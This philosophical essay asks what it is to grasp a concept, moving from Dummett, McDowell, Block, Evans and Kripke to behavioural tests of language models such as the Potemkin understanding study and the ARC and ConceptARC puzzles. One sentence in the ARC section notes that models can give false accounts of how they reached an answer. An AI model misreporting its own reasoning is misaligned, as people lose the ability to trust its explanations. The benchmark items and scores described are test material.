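Dummett published a reply alongside "In Defence of Modesty" in 1987. According to Heck, he conceded that we hear other people as saying things, not just making noises. This would have been a serious concession if his case for meaning-free descriptions had rested on the opposite view.

Heck argues that Dummett's demand didn't rest on the view that listeners hear only noises, because it concerned what gives a speaker's words their meaning, not how a listener knows what she said. When a tiler says "That is square", McDowell may be right that her apprentice simply hears what she said. We can still ask what makes her words mean that the tile is square, rather than that it is blue or nothing at all. Dummett wanted an answer to this second question. It is true that people use "That is square" to say that something is square, but that is what we were trying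 to explain. Davidson excluded facts about meaning from his radical interpreter's evidence for the same reason, and nobody would say that he did so because he thought listeners hear only noises.

Özaltun partly agrees with Heck. Both think that words are distinct from what they express, so we can ask what connects them, and that the fact that fluent speakers never experience them separately doesn't answer this question. Heck makes a similar point about perception. Even if an experience of a lamp on a desk couldn't have been that very experience without presenting a lamp, we could still ask what makes it an experience of a lamp.

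Sanford Shieh also argued, in a 1998 paper that Heck cites, that Dummett's manifestation requirement comes from connections between the notions of meaning, assertion and justification. On his interpretation, we have no clearly coherent idea of how two speakers could attach different meanings to a sentence while agreeing on what would justify asserting it. For example, two tilers mean different things by "square" if one thinks four equal sides are enough to justify calling a tile square and the other also insists on right angles. Shieh rejects the usual reading, on which Dummett largely agreed with Quine, whose account of language was openly behaviourist, and was driven by worries about how we find out what other people mean.

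This makes Dummett look much less like Quine, because treating something as a justification involves more than making a sound in its presence. Dummett himself said that the philosophy of language could not do without the notion of knowledge. But Shieh's interpretation doesn't clearly escape McDowell's dilemma. To find out what the tilers count as justifying "That is square", we have to recognise some of their utterances as assertions and others as reasons for them. McDowell would ask how we could do that without understanding what they were saying.

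McDowell had his own answer to what makes words mean what they do, although Heck calls it thin. He held that a sentence means that snow is white if interpreting it that way fits into a wider account that makes sense of what its speakers do, given their beliefs, their other attitudes and the facts around them. Heck observes that this answer makes it hard for McDowell to complain that listeners don't consult facts about use, because they don't consult facts about what would make a stranger's behaviour intelligible either.

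McDowell also thought there was little to be puzzled about here. He pointed to statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", which are obviously correct to anyone who understands them. If a theory of meaning can consist of such statements, there may seem to be no further question about what makes it correct. Heck replies that the statement is obvious, but the fact it reports could have been otherwise, since we might have used "white" to mean black. Similarly, "I am here" is true whenever anyone says it, but a woman who wakes up in an unfamiliar hospital and asks "Why am I here?" wants to know what brought her there, and it wouldn't help to tell her that "here" refers to wherever the speaker is.

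Heck seems right that there is a real question about what makes words mean what they do, but it doesn't follow that the question has the sort of answer Dummett was looking for. Heck expects some branch of empirical linguistics, one that may not exist yet, to answer it eventually, and says we currently have little idea what the answers would look like.

### A third way to describe use

Even if Dummett had a good reason to avoid meaning-laden descriptions, he still needed something better than a record of noises. Heck's suggestion begins by separating what words mean from what people think. We could say that the tiler uttered her sentence intending her apprentice to believe that she believed the tile was square, and to come to believe this by recognising her intention. This is roughly how Grice explained what speakers mean. The description mentions her thoughts but not the meaning of her words,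 so it could help explain how her words get their meaning. But it assumes that she can think of things as square, so Dummett wouldn't accept it, and it wouldn't help anyone find out whether she had the concept.

Heck then describes a notion of use that Dummett could accept, with the past tense as an example. To explain what "It was raining" means, we shouldn't mention what past-tense sentences mean or assume that speakers already have thoughts about the past. But we can mention what "It is raining" means, because nobody could understand the past-tense sentence without understanding the present-tense one. We can also say that speakers have beliefs and intentions, and that their beliefs are connected in the right way with what they and other people assert. This description is not behaviourist, and it doesn't presuppose the understanding we are trying to explain.

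The most basic words are the hardest cases, because there are no simpler sentences to rely on. For these words, Heck distinguishes the capacity to think and reason at all from the capacity to have particular thoughts. If the general capacity comes before language, we can describe speakers as having beliefs and intentions from the start, as long as we don't say they already have the beliefs these words express.

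For the tile, such a description might be that the tiler accepts the sentence "That is square", forms a belief as a result, gives it up if a ruler shows that the sides are unequal, and uses it to decide where to put the tile. Dummett's view that meaning depends on what would settle a dispute would help to add detail to the part about the ruler. Özaltun cites Dummett's 2007 reply to McDowell for this view. By itself, the reply is open to the same objection as Shieh's interpretation, since we have to recognise a dispute before we can see what settles it. It does better as part of Heck's description, which allows us to say from the start that the two people have beliefs and are trying to resolve a disagreement.

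It isn't obvious that this restores the rationality of speech. Suppose the tiler puts the tile back in its box. "She had a belief that she formed on accepting a certain sentence" doesn't give her reason for doing so. "She believed that it was square, and she needed an oblong" does, but it does so by specifying what she believed. A supporter of Heck's suggestion could reply that once we know enough about which measurements would change her mind and how the belief guides her actions, we are entitled to call it a belief about squares. To be convincing, this reply would need a good deal of detail, including which inferences she found obvious, because measuring and handling tiles can't distinguish *square* from other concepts that fit the same shapes.

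Heck admits doubting whether anyone could develop such a description in detail for the most basic words. Heck presented the paper at MIT in 1997 but didn't publish it until 2007, and attributes the delay to finding the position less attractive than before. Heck claims only that McDowell's general arguments don't establish that Dummett has to be a behaviourist, because they give no principled reason why use couldn't be described in this third way.

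Özaltun argues that neither Dummett nor McDowell would be satisfied. She contrasts speaking with cycling. A cyclist intends to cycle, but she needn't intend the particular movements of her arms and legs, and we can describe those without mentioning her mind. But a speaker, unless she is a parrot or a child copying sounds, chooses her words because of what she takes them to mean. So even when we say "She uttered the sentence 'That is square'", we credit her with knowledge of meanings. Özaltun objects that such knowledge isn't open to view in the way Dummett required, because it wouldn't allow us to tell English from the Martian language that sounds the same. She also objects that the description presupposes a capacity for thought, so it can't explain thought as Dummett wanted. She concludes that McDowell was right and that only behaviourist descriptions would meet Dummett's demand.

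The objection about knowledge of meanings better fits *Reason and Language*, where Heck argues that speakers consciously know what their sentences mean. The description proposed in *Use and Meaning* mentions beliefs and intentions but doesn't need to attribute that knowledge to speakers. The objection about thought applies to it directly, and Heck openly accepts that the capacity to think comes first. How serious this is depends on what a full-blooded theory has to explain. A theory of what thinking is can't start with creatures that already think, but a theory of what it is to have a particular concept, such as *square*, can. This narrower theory would give up one of Dummett's main aims, but it would not be behaviourist, and it would be enough for a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has grasped what a square is.

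### Hearing a machine

The dispute between McDowell and Dummett was about human speakers, so we have to infer what it implies for language models. McDowell's listener already shares a practice with the speaker, as the tiler and her apprentice do when they speak the same language, measure the same tiles and argue about the crooked ones. If a chatbot is given four corner points and produces the sentence "That is a square", an English speaker will understand it as immediately as if the tiler had said it. She would also understand it immediately if it came from a parrot, or from a machine that printed English sentences at random. The experience of understanding a sentence is therefore not evidence that whatever produced it meant anything. Between people, we can usually rely on this experience because other speakers of our language share the practice, but we can't assume that a model does, since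 the test was meant to settle that question.

A defender of McDowell could argue that chatbots already take part in the practice, since people hold long conversations with them, correct their mistakes and accept their corrections. That may be right, but we would then need to know what taking part requires, and whether exchanging text is enough when the practice includes picking up tiles and measuring them. It would be difficult to answer without saying what it is to have the concept, which a modest theory is not meant to do.

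Heck's third description doesn't settle the matter for machines either. We can mention the tiler's beliefs and intentions when we describe how she uses "square" because nobody seriously doubts that she has them. People do doubt that language models have any, so a tester who described a model this way would first have to show that it did. She could avoid this by keeping a meaning-free record of the corner points and the strings the model produced in response. But she would then have to explain how such a record could show that the model was thinking about squares, and McDowell's objection was that nobody has explained this even for people.

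## Systems that behave alike but work differently inside

A complete record of what a model was asked and answered would not show how it arrived at its answers. Dummett thought the way a speaker arrives at answers couldn't matter to whether the speaker understands, and he was ready to credit a robot with understanding whatever its internal mechanism. Block quotes Dummett's remark about the robot and, in the same paper, describes a machine that he thinks proves this view wrong.

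### A machine that looks up its replies

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. On this definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of sentences. By "intelligent" Block meant able to think at all, not clever. The definition covers every question the judge could have asked, including those she didn't, so for typed conversation it is about as demanding as Dummett's condition.

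Block then imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

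Suppose the judge types the corner points (0, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 2) and asks whether they form a square. The machine prints "No, the angles are wrong" because a programmer wrote that reply to that exact question. If the judge lists the same corners in another order, the machine uses a different entry. It never compares sides or angles. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that even being able to respond sensibly to everything isn't enough for intelligence. His own view, which he called psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the kind of internal processing that produces it. This view rules out some kinds of processing without requiring any particular kind, so Block could still accept that Martians with unfamiliar minds were intelligent.

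Block argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own intelligence, even if its designers had supplied the methods. He was answering the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. But if the lookup machine makes a good pun, somebody thought of that pun and stored it. Block compared the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

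Block thought the machine was unintelligent because it does so little with a question. The comparison suggests that the problem is where the replies came from, but he says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, without any programmers. He thought intelligence required richer processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of reasoning and learning, but admitted that he couldn't say much more about what this richness was.

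### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model could produce 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different strings of 100 tokens, roughly the length of a paragraph. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the plausible paragraphs alone would still outnumber the atoms. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word. At that rate, there would be about 2^375, or 10^113, plausible paragraphs of 100 tokens, or some 75 words.

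Shieber worked out how long a conversation such a machine could keep up if it had to store a reply to everything the judge might say. If the machine can store N bits and the conversation carries β bits per second, the longest test it can pass lasts about

t = log₂ N / β seconds.

The calculation uses a generous value for N, the machine's storage in bits. It assumes a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube one Planck length across, which is vastly smaller than an atom. That gives about 5 × 10^183 bits. People speak at around 200 words a minute, so β, the rate of information in conversation, is about 17 bits per second, and the machine could converse for 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add less than a second, because each further second of conversation multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000. Signals also take time to cross a large store, which reduces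 the figure to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

Block anticipated this kind of objection. His own estimate was 10^1500 conversations, but he replied that the machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. One would also be enough to refute Dummett's manifestation requirement, since it is supposed to follow from what understanding is.

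A table-lookup program is a much weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of thinking than to treating it as the definition of thinking. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) reports an argument by Copeland and Proudfoot that Turing never meant to define thinking, so his test needed to work only in the actual world. Similarly, a doctor can trust a blood test even if she can imagine a creature for which it would give the wrong result. Shieber goes further, arguing that a behavioural test can itself reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions that critics impose. For example, if a system talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge brings up, we can conclude that it isn't just reading out stored replies.

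Real systems must therefore combine memory with more general methods. A language model may have memorised the answer to a famous geometry problem but still have to work out the answer to the next one. But a general method can be very poor. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program would print "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It could respond this way to countless sentences nobody had typed before, but it had no idea what a father is, just as Block's machine has no idea what a square is. Block's secondary suggestion, a smaller set of stored conversations supplemented with tricks like Weizenbaum's, is closer to what testers have to worry about.

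### Whether a table could think

Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should also require a system to avoid exponential explosion, in which each further exchange multiplies the resources needed. Block answered that this conceded his point by making intelligence depend on how a system produces its replies. He also thought the new condition was hard to state. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it long enough for our needs. If postponing it is enough, some version of the lookup machine might qualify too. Shieber's figures make it look unlikely that pure lookup could qualify this way, but Block's first answer still holds.

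Another response is to deny that the machine behaves intelligently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* attributes its lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. For this to work, something in the machine's conversation must reveal that it isn't intelligent. It might fail to discuss recent news, for example, because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Block replied that the programmers could make it imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years.

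McDermott disputes the claim that a table is obviously mindless. He imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk just as she would, and supposes we agree that it thinks. Compilers, which turn programs into faster equivalents, often "unroll" a loop by replacing repeated use of the same instructions with several copies of them. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler could in principle unroll the whole program into an enormous tree of instructions to print a certain reply if the judge has typed certain things. Every step preserves what the program does, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that the table might be an intelligent program in an optimised form.

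This is a good reason not to dismiss the table just because looking things up is menial work for a person. But something important could still change along the way, just as a man who loses one hair at a time goes bald although no single hair makes the difference. In the original program, the same few instructions might handle every question about squares, so an error in them would spoil all the answers. In the unrolled version, each answer has its own entry, so an error in one doesn't affect the others. Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher, used a difference of this kind to explain what it is to know the meanings of individual words.

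### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981 Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while the predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy. Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald.

A theory of meaning for this language could list what each sentence means, which takes 100 axioms. A second theory, built like Davidson's, needs only 21: ten for what the names denote, ten for what the predicates are true of, and one for combining a name with a predicate. From these we can work out what each sentence means. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so if a speaker understands all 100, her use of them fits both theories equally well.

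Evans thought the theories nevertheless made different claims about the speaker, as Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. If the list is the right theory, she has 100 separate states, each causing her to understand one sentence. If the second theory is right, she has 20 states, one for each word. She uses two of them to understand each sentence, and each state helps her understand ten sentences. Evans called having these states tacit knowledge because they explain her competence even though she may be unable to put what she knows into words.

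One kind of evidence comes from learning. Suppose we teach someone only the 19 sentences that contain "a" or "F", which together include every name and every predicate. If she then understands the other 81 sentences without further teaching, that is strong evidence that she has the states the second theory requires. A learner who had only a list would have no way to work out what "Gb" meant when she first heard it.

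The other kind of evidence comes from which sentences a speaker loses after an injury. If she has a separate state for each word, destroying the state for "a" removes all ten sentences about John. Destroying the states for both "a" and "F" removes 10 + 10 − 1 = 19, because "Fa" contains both words. A speaker who has a list instead loses only one sentence per entry. She could lose the same 19 sentences, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for an injury to destroy exactly those entries.

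Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, required that a single state explain everything the speaker does in line with a given axiom. He also used revision as evidence for such a state. Suppose a speaker has taken "F" to mean bald and learns from one conversation about John that it means bearded. If she immediately understands the other nine sentences with "F" differently too, they probably all depended on one state. Revision can also distinguish the 21-axiom theory from a 20-axiom theory that builds the rule for combining words into the axiom for each predicate. If speakers began to combine a name and a predicate to deny something instead of asserting it, someone with a single state for combining words would need to make one change, while someone with the 20-axiom arrangement would need to make ten.

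All this evidence is behavioural, but it covers how an ability grows, changes and breaks down as well as how well someone does on the 100 sentences today. With artificial networks, researchers can remove or alter internal states themselves instead of waiting for an injury. But Davies's criterion is harder to apply to networks than to Evans's imaginary speaker, because a network may respond to "a" through thousands of numbers that it also uses to respond to other names. If a state must be a separate part, such a network looks no different from a list, even if it handles new sentences perfectly well. It would be more reasonable to count a pattern spread over many activations as a state, provided that changing the pattern affects the right sentences together.

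### Wright's objection

Wright agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doesn't see why it should favour a theory stated in terms of meaning. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add claims about causes, such as "A single brain state is involved in this speaker's competence with every sentence that contains 'a'." The expanded list predicts the same patterns of learning and loss as the 21-axiom theory. The evidence therefore shows how the speaker's states are organised, but not that any of them is knowledge that "a" denotes John.

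Wright also noticed that the theory has 21 axioms, but Evans speaks of only 20 states. On Evans's account, to know tacitly that "a" denotes John is to be disposed, on hearing "a" with any predicate one knows, to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is as the predicate describes. Someone with such a disposition for every word already knows how to combine words, so no further state corresponds to the last axiom. Yet without that axiom, one couldn't derive the meaning of a single sentence from the theory. The account also explains knowing a name partly in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate partly in terms of knowing names. Wright accepts that this reflects how we ordinarily think of understanding words, but he still expects a proper description of a disposition to specify when it will show without referring back to the same disposition.

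Evans's defenders can point out that the list with its causal additions leaves something unexplained. It includes the fact that the ten sentences containing "a" share a state and the fact that all ten are about John, but it doesn't connect them. The 21-axiom theory connects these facts, which is an advantage in explanation, but we can accept that advantage without treating each axiom as the description of a separate disposition.

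Wright compares speakers with homing pigeons. To explain how pigeons find their way home, we might write a program that takes in whatever a pigeon can sense from an unfamiliar place and works out which way to fly, then investigate whether pigeons embody that program. Nobody would conclude that the birds know the program, and each of its axioms needn't correspond to a single brain state. Wright suggests that a theory of meaning could likewise be a program that works out a sentence's meaning from its parts. He admits that this proposal urgently needs an account of what it is for a system to "embody" information. Claims that a language model's activations contain information about squares need the same account.

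Wright also rejects Evans's suggestion that brain science would settle the matter. He thinks we would need the evidence about learning and loss to decide which theory of the brain to accept. Similarly, researchers can't tell where one state ends and another begins by inspecting a network's numbers unless they also know which abilities the network gains and loses together.

### The rat and the Generality Constraint

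Evans gave a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge of what "square" means is all there is to grasping the concept. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it. We may casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this adds nothing to saying that the food once made it sick and that it now stays away. A person who believes that something is poisonous can avoid it, keep her family away from it, poison an enemy with it, or take a little more of it every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. Wright says we would begin to have a reason to take talk of the rat's beliefs seriously if it started moving the food to a rival's feeding place.

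By this standard, tacit knowledge that "a" denotes John isn't a belief, because its only use is to help the speaker understand sentences that contain "a". Wright thinks it is even less like a belief than the rat's aversion, because we can't say what desire it combines with or what the speaker would do with it if she wanted something else. An ordinary belief that John is bald, by contrast, might lead her to buy him a hat, or to lie about it if she wanted to spare his feelings.

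Evans proposed a related requirement for thought in *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death. According to his Generality Constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every other thing *b* she can think about. If she can think that the tile is square and that the table is heavy, she can also think that the table is square and the tile is heavy. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a number being bald.

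The constraint requires more than having all the combinations. A list of 100 sentences can pair each of ten names with each of ten predicates, yet someone who had only the list would use ten unrelated abilities to understand the ten sentences with "F". Evans thought that a person who understands these sentences as we do uses one ability in all ten. A tester could try *square* in unfamiliar combinations and for unfamiliar purposes, perhaps by asking a model whether a square rug would fit in a round room, or how to cut a rectangular cake into square pieces. Good answers would be evidence of a single ability, and the patterns of learning and loss would provide more.

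### Plus and quus

Finding that a system has one general ability still leaves the question of which rule it follows. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with addition. Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks me for 68 + 57, and I answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" I have always meant "quus", which works like this:

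x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If I meant quus, I should have answered 5. My earlier answers don't count against this suggestion, since plus and quus give the same answer for every sum I have done. Rules I gave myself don't help either. I may have told myself to count out two heaps of marbles, put them together and count the result, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus".

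I could reply that I was disposed to answer 125 all along, even if nobody had asked. This appeals to potential behaviour, as Dummett's condition does, and it rules out the original quus. But Kripke argued that dispositions can't settle what I mean in general. They are finite, since some numbers are so long that I would die before I finished reading them. They also include dispositions to make mistakes. If I regularly forget to carry when I add long columns, I am disposed to give answers that aren't the sum, but we don't conclude that I mean some strange function that includes my errors. We could consider only what I would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no lapses of attention. But those answers would be relevant only if I still followed the rule I follow now, which is what the sceptic wants us to establish.

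Kripke argued that an adding machine's mechanism does not by itself determine which function it computes, because machines are also finite and can break down. A machine with room for twelve digits gives no correct answer to longer sums, and its gears may slip or its wires melt. If we say that it adds but sometimes malfunctions, we are relying on a standard of correct working. For an ordinary machine, its designers' intentions supply that standard. Without them, we could equally say that the machine perfectly computes a function that matches addition except where its gears would slip.

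A mechanism can still provide evidence about particular alternatives. A machine built to compute quus in the obvious way would include a part that compares each number with 57. If engineers examine a machine and find only parts that add digits and carry, they have good reason to expect it to answer 125. They would be right to prefer the explanation that the machine adds over a more complicated one that fits the same observations. Kripke's sceptic, however, was asking what makes one answer correct and another a mistake. Perfectly predicting the machine's answers wouldn't show which of them were mistakes.

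### What this leaves for internal evidence

Suppose two models answer the same 300 corner-point questions correctly. Inside one, researchers find a computation that compares the four sides and then the two diagonals, which together are enough to identify a square. The other matches many of the questions to its training text and for the rest compares only the sides. The researchers can then predict that the second model will call an unfamiliar rhombus a square. Dummett could accept this use of internal evidence as a way of working out what the model would do in untested cases.

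Internal evidence can also reveal differences that a shape-sorting test would miss. A third model might classify every figure as the first does, but do so by counting axes of symmetry. For Dummett, this would be a difference in understanding only if it showed in how the models used "square", perhaps in which inferences they treated as obvious. Block would leave open whether it mattered. Evans's work gives researchers something more definite to look for in both models, namely whether the same state is involved in answering questions about square gardens, square tiles and square roots of areas, or whether each has a separate mechanism.

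If the researchers find such a state, they will want to call it a state for squares. Wright objects that the state's place in the network doesn't establish this, and Kripke's argument applies when the state responds to the wrong thing. If it becomes active for a tile whose angles are a degree out, the model may have mistaken the tile for a square, or it may be correctly applying a looser concept that covers such tiles. The researchers can't tell which from a description of the computation, however detailed, unless they already have a standard for what the model should have answered.

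## Behavioural tests scored by people who already have the concept

Most behavioural tests score a model against an answer key, a set of judgements about what counts as correct, made by people who have the concept. The key may be a list of answers, a program someone wrote to check answers, or the opinion of a person who reads them. The testers' grasp of the concept can influence the test when they choose the questions, decide on the right answers, and mark the model's responses.

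### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often conclude from a few answers that a pupil has grasped a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked what justifies this and whether the justification extends to language models. They answered that people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will define "haiku" wrongly and write haikus that all go wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to catch the mistake.

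To make this precise, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each string a 1 (valid) or a 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that satisfies this condition:

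if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept. Kripke's "quus" agrees with "plus" on every sum a pupil has done, but teachers don't set questions to rule out quus, because pupils don't make that mistake.

A machine might interpret a concept in a way no person would. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues called this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. They concluded that exams designed for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. This reasoning seems sound, but finding out how models misunderstand concepts requires an experiment.

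The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then gave the models three kinds of task. For *haiku*, a model might have to say whether a poem was a haiku, write one that included the word "gravity", or complete one with a section missing. GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but not apply it, and it recognised afterwards that its own words didn't rhyme.

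The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, while guessing would have got half of them wrong. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would count as 100%.

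Showing that these failures are unlike human ones would require knowing how people who can define the concepts do on the same tasks, which the study didn't measure. It relies instead on selected mistakes that the researchers think nobody who understood the concept would make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If some people can define a haiku but can't recognise one, the definition isn't a keystone by the study's standard. The post also criticises the doubling, but it mistakenly halves the writing and editing rates, which the researchers had not doubled. Its author still expects people to fail less often than the models did, which is plausible but untested.

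Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples, so the problem isn't just that definitions are easy to memorise.

The testers relied on their own grasp of the concepts at every stage. They marked the definitions, wrote some of the literary examples and judged the models' literary attempts. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, while programs checked the games that models constructed or edited. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed biases such as "naive cynicism" (assuming that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own), and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

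The choice of answer key may have affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of the game theory examples, where a calculation usually settles the answer, but about 41% of the bias examples. It may have a better grasp of zero-sum games than of naive cynicism. But competent people may disagree about some of the bias examples.

The extra conditions in the writing tasks cause a similar difficulty. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task of this kind. One task was to construct a three-by-three payoff table, with no number repeated, that had a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A student who fully understood Pareto optimality could still need several attempts.

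### Models that mark their own examples

A model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it might have either a consistent, slightly wrong idea of the concept or conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own answers in separate conversations and asked whether they were examples of the concept.

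Without the doubling, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance. The two most consistent models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The worst figures may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

In this test the researchers supplied only the concepts, and the model both wrote the examples and graded them. If its grades contradict its examples, something has gone wrong, but a model can be consistent and still wrong. For example, a model that classified every rhombus as a square would accept its own rhombuses as squares and get a perfect score.

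Another test started with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and mark its own answers. It also had to insert subtle errors into its answers and mark the altered versions. The models' marks differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, again without the doubling. In one case, a model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers would be third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

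The researchers called this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the mark must be wrong. But a model could lose count of the generations and still have a good grasp of what a cousin is. The instructions also told the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so it could reject a right answer because of a small flaw in the explanation. The LessWrong post calls it puzzling that DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 about its own examples but less consistent here. The strict instructions might help explain this, because a model that reasons at length may find more flaws to object to.

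### Puzzles with an intended rule

Models may have read thousands of definitions of "haiku", so some researchers prefer puzzles that each have their own rule. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the best-known set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

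In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) organised puzzles of this kind around 16 simple concepts, such as *inside and outside* or *same and different*. They designed all 480 test grids to be easy for people. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of them, the program that had won an ARC competition solved 52%, and GPT-4 solved 25%.

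One model soon caught up with people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the puzzles as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colours. OpenAI's o3 solved 77%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 60%. People who saw the puzzles as images had solved 73% on their first attempt.

The researchers also asked the models to state the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked for all the examples but had nothing to do with top and bottom, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to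 find the values that occurred least often and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

In one comparison where the models could also run Python code, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and from Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. But the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and had no human rules for incorrect grids. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they couldn't use shortcuts based on the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use such shortcuts if they could, but nobody has tested this.

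A correct grid therefore shows that the model found a rule that works in the case tested, but not which rule. A model that used an unintended rule may still have the concepts *top* and *bottom*, because nobody told it to use them. But its use of such a rule shows that a score on these puzzles isn't a direct measure of how well it grasps those concepts.

A model's stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer, since models can give false accounts of how they did a sum. The stated rules matched the grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined, so the models seldom stated one rule and followed another in their answers. But when the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, the rules fell into the same category on all three runs only about 55% of the time.

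A computer can check whether two grids match, but someone has to decide whether "remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions" expresses the intended rule. The team decided by comparing the models' rules with those the puzzle designers had in mind. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. They were describing what the models had written in terms of its meaning. McDowell thought descriptions of this kind could not explain what having a concept consists in, but they can still provide evidence that a model has used the concept *top*.

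### Putting one rule to several uses

The closest successor to the Potemkin study with models from 2026 uses ARC puzzles instead of familiar concepts. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, on 400 public puzzles. As well as solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
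- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it;
- make a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The tasks have something in common with Evans's Generality Constraint, because a solver who has grasped the rule should be able to use it for all these purposes.

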